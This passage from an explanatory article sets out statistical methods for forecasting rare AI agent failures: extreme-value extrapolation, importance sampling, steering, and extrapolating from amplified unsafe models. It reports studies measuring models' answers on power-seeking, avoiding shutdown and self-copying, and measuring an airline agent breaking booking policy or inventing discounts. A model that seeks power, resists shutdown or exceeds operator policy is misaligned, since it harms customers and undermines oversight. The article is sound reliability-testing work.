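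log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here S(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ. To find Q, the score that only one request in n exceeds, they set this share to 1/n:

log(1/n) = aQ + b

Q = −(log n + b) / a

The solution printed in the paper has log n − b instead of log n + b, which appears to be a sign error. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* and solved the line as above.

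Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million, and the riskiest has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Then −log p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, as n grows tenfold from 100 to 1,000. On a straight line, it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in n.

| Number of requests (n) | −log p for the 1-in-n request | Elicitation probability |
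|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |

In this example, a is −5.68 and b is −19.5, so using the wrong sign in the formula would give a probability of 99% at 10,000 requests. If the line also held for all larger numbers, the agent would fail about 1.3 times in a million requests, and the riskiest 0.1% of requests would cause over 90% of the failures.

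The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values. For many kinds of data, the largest of many independent values follows one of three standard distributions. One of them, the Gumbel distribution, gives a straight line in this kind of plot. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect a Gumbel distribution here, but whether a particular agent's scores follow it has to be tested.

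### How accurate the extrapolation was

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on misuse. They generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and pathogens. For most tests, they measured how likely four Claude models from 2024 were to reply with one particular harmful sentence. They could calculate this likelihood from the models' token probabilities without generating any replies.

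Forecasts of the highest probability among 90,000 requests, made from only 900 requests, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all tests of the worst request, the figure was 72%. The average error in those tests was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

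Only 34% of these forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error. Schwarzer and Niekum show that a line fitted to ten points tends to forecast too high even when the true relationship is straight, which may explain why overestimates were more common.

In another experiment, closer to an operator's situation, Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 system prompts that made it an assistant in fields such as sales or medicine. They then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by only about 15% on average. But choosing between two answers is much simpler than dealing with a customer, and none of these experiments measured breaches of a customer-service policy.

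An agent can break a policy in many different words, so the tester has to sample many replies to each request and count the failures, rather than compute the probability of one fixed sentence. If a request has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 100 replies will contain no failures 99% of the time. Jones and colleagues tried this on a smaller scale, with 100 to 500 replies per request, and correctly forecast whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50% in 75% of cases. They suggested importance sampling as a way to measure small probabilities with fewer samples.

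### Making failures common and reweighting them

*Importance sampling* samples replies from an altered version of the agent that fails often, then gives each failure less weight. Suppose an agent wrongly cancels a departed flight in 1 of 10,000 replies to a certain message. A tester who samples 1,000 replies has a 90% chance of seeing no failure. An altered version writes the same wrong reply 20% of the time, which is 2,000 times as often. About 200 of its 1,000 replies are failures, and each counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. The total is 0.1 failures in 1,000 replies, or 1 in 10,000.

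In general, the estimate from N replies is:

(1/N) Σᵢ f(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is 1 if reply xᵢ is a failure and 0 otherwise, p(xᵢ) is the reply's probability under the original agent, and q(xᵢ) is its probability under the altered one. The estimate is correct on average if the altered agent can produce every failure the original can.

A single estimate can still be far off. Suppose the original agent also promises a voucher in 9 of 10,000 replies, and the altered agent does so in only 1 of 100,000. The true failure rate is now 10 in 10,000. In 99% of tests, none of the altered agent's 1,000 replies promises a voucher, and the estimate is still about 1 in 10,000. In nearly all the others, a single voucher reply has a weight of 90 and raises the estimate to about 900 in 10,000.

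Long replies make the weights less stable, because the weight of a reply is the product of one ratio for each token, so small differences compound (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*). If the original agent gave each of 200 tokens a probability 5% higher than the altered agent did, the weight would be about 17,000.

Angell and colleagues made their altered models by *activation steering*, which shifts a model's internal activity in a direction associated with the unwanted behaviour. Their estimates matched direct counts but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. For example, 500 replies were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

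Most of their requests were harmful, but they also measured flattery and made-up information in replies to harmless questions, which matter more for customer service. They had to choose leading questions because ordinary ones hardly ever produced either behaviour. They tested only single replies, and note that extending the method to whole conversations would require a simulated user.

Yang and colleagues retrained the altered model to make the failure more likely while keeping the weights stable. They tested this on more than 300 rare events, some as unlikely as 1 in a billion. For the rarest events in one group, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling. But the models were small, with at most 2.6 billion parameters, and an estimate from 128 replies could still be off by a factor of about 16.

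Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model but repeatedly shift effort towards unfinished replies that look likely to end in a failure.

### Sampling the requests that cause trouble

Importance sampling can also change the mix of requests instead of the model. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, did this with school maths problems. They wrote nine templates in which names and numbers could vary, each with about 100,000 versions, and tested three small models. Their method works like this:

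1. Draw versions of a problem at random and run the model on them.
2. Find which names and numbers occur most often in the failures, after correcting for how often the method drew them.
3. Draw those names and numbers more often in the next round, and repeat for ten rounds.
4. Mix in some ordinary random draws, so that no weight becomes extremely large.
5. Estimate the failure rate, dividing the chance of drawing each failed version at random by the method's chance of drawing it, and using the result as that failure's weight. Versions that the method favours therefore count for less.

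This works when a few inputs cause most of the failures. On one template, about 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, were on problems containing the fraction 2/7. In one example from Kim and colleagues, the model calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24.

The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template. Most were far smaller, many below a factor of five. The large saving depended on giving the model 16 attempts at each problem and counting only the majority answer, which removes occasional slips and leaves consistent mistakes. With four attempts, that saving nearly disappeared. The model gets only one attempt with a customer, so an airline should expect savings closer to the smaller ones.

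An airline could write similar templates for the requests it receives, varying the fare, the hours since booking and whether the flight has left. Kim and colleagues could treat every version of a maths problem as equally likely, but the airline would have to find out how often each combination occurs in real requests before it could calculate an overall failure rate.

### Extrapolating from an amplified model

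A model is often much more likely to misbehave before safety training than after it. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, mixed the token probabilities of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version that rarely refuses harmful requests. They measured how often several mixtures complied, fitted a line to the logarithms of those rates, and extended it to the original model. This method needed up to 30 times fewer replies than direct sampling to identify which requests the original model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts.

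Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, developed the idea further. They trained Qwen3-8B to write more secure code. In one test, it had to complete a function that compares two secret codes. An ordinary comparison can leak information through the time it takes, so the model should use a special function instead. Their method has three steps:

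1. **Amplify.** Compare the model's token probabilities before and after the training, and shift them in the opposite direction. One step undoes the training, and further steps make the model worse than it was originally.
2. **Locate.** Sample replies at various numbers of steps, without grading them, and measure how far the model's probabilities have moved. This helps find a point where failures are common but the model doesn't yet fail nearly all the time.
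3. **Estimate.** Grade 1,024 replies at that point. The share that fail gives the failure rate there, and the token probabilities of the failures show how fast the rate changes with each step. Extend that trend back to the trained model.

In the example with secret codes, 124 of 1,024 replies failed at a point 5.5 steps from the trained model. If each step back toward the trained model divided the failure rate by five (an invented figure), 5.5 steps would divide it by about 7,000, and the estimate for the trained model would be 1.7 failures in 100,000 replies.

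Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 such estimates with direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three. The method worked for failure rates down to about 1 in 100,000. As a cross-check, they also applied importance sampling to the same graded replies. The table shows five of the harder tests, in which the model wrote longer pieces of code. A value of 1 would be a perfect estimate.

| Share of real failures whose code also appeared in the amplified failures | Failures per 100,000, direct count | Extrapolated estimate ÷ direct count | Reweighted estimate ÷ direct count |
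|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0% | 10 | 0.86 | 11 |
| 12% | 8 | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 90% | 390 | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 97% | 19 | 1.88 | 1.08 |

Reweighting worked well when the amplified model failed in the same ways as the real one, and very badly otherwise. Extrapolation depended less on this match, but its estimates were off by a factor of eight in one test and five in another. An operator can't tell in advance whether the two models fail in the same ways, because calculating the figures in the first column requires a collection of real failures.

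A reader's comment on Pernice and Aranguri's article explains how extrapolation can underestimate a failure rate. Suppose a model calls a user a "numbskull" once in a million replies and a "buffoon" once in 100,000, while a less safe version of the model says "numbskull" often and "buffoon" almost never. The extrapolated trend would then reflect only "numbskull", and the estimated rate of insults would be about a tenth of the true rate.

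Few operators have a less safe version of the model they rent. Angell and colleagues mention prompting as another way to make one, so an airline might delete from its system prompt the rule against changing basic economy bookings. To reweight the resulting failures, the airline would need the probability of each reply both with and without the rule, but the model's provider may not supply those probabilities.

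### When the situation is new

All these estimates rest on assumptions that are most likely to fail in situations nobody planned for. One is that the test requests come from the same population as the real ones. Suppose again that 1 customer in 2,000 asks to cancel a departed flight and the agent wrongly agrees one time in five, but otherwise makes no mistakes. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would probably contain no such request. The ten highest scores would then come from requests the agent handles well, and extending the line through them would not help estimate failures on departed flights. The next 100,000 conversations would contain about 50 of these requests and 10 failures.

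Schwarzer and Niekum found evidence of this weakness using real prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, the public collection of conversations, and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the highest probability for all eleven models. In a separate experiment, they made the test prompts milder than the later prompts, and the forecast's squared error more than quadrupled. Jones and colleagues did not study such shifts.

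Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst cases become easier to forecast. On the toxic prompts, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about three. But the method requires access to the model's weights and examples of the rare requests, and an airline can't provide examples of requests it hasn't anticipated.

Tool use creates rare situations of its own. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a step where a tool returns a wrong value. Agents seldom reach such a step, so almost all the effort in complete test runs goes to other steps, and a short trial may not include one at all.

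The estimates also assume that the grader is right about very rare failures. Importance sampling doesn't remove false alarms, because it reweights them along with everything else. In the example with a true rate of 1 in 10,000, suppose the grader also wrongly flags 0.5% of good replies. The estimate would be about 0.51%, or 51 times the true rate. Kim and colleagues avoided this because every maths problem has a known answer, but grading against a written policy is more prone to error. In *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025), human annotators dismissed some of the policy violations reported by a grading model, for example because the reply contained only generic or fictional information.

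The grader may have no rule that covers a new situation. For example, the airline's 24-hour rule doesn't mention departed flights, so a grader that read it literally would approve every refund for a departed flight booked that day. The measured elicitation probability would then be zero, however many replies the airline sampled.

Someone has to specify a failure before anyone can estimate its probability or make it more common. An airline can make a failure more common by deleting the rule that forbids it, but only if it thought to write that rule. A model that breaks known rules more often may be no more likely to fail in ways nobody anticipated, such as inventing a discount for a bereaved customer.

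Operators can also estimate how often an agent will fail in ways they haven't yet seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) builds on a statistical method that I. J. Good published in 1953. Good's method divides the number of types seen exactly once by the sample size. If an airline reads 20,000 random conversations and finds twelve types of failure, three of them only once, it can estimate that about 3 in 20,000 future conversations will contain a new type. The 2026 paper develops an upper limit on this rate that remains valid when the operator repeatedly checks the results during testing to decide whether to continue.

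This estimate doesn't show what the unseen failures are or how much harm they would do. It requires a random sample of the conversations the agent will have, and a grader who can recognise new kinds of failure.
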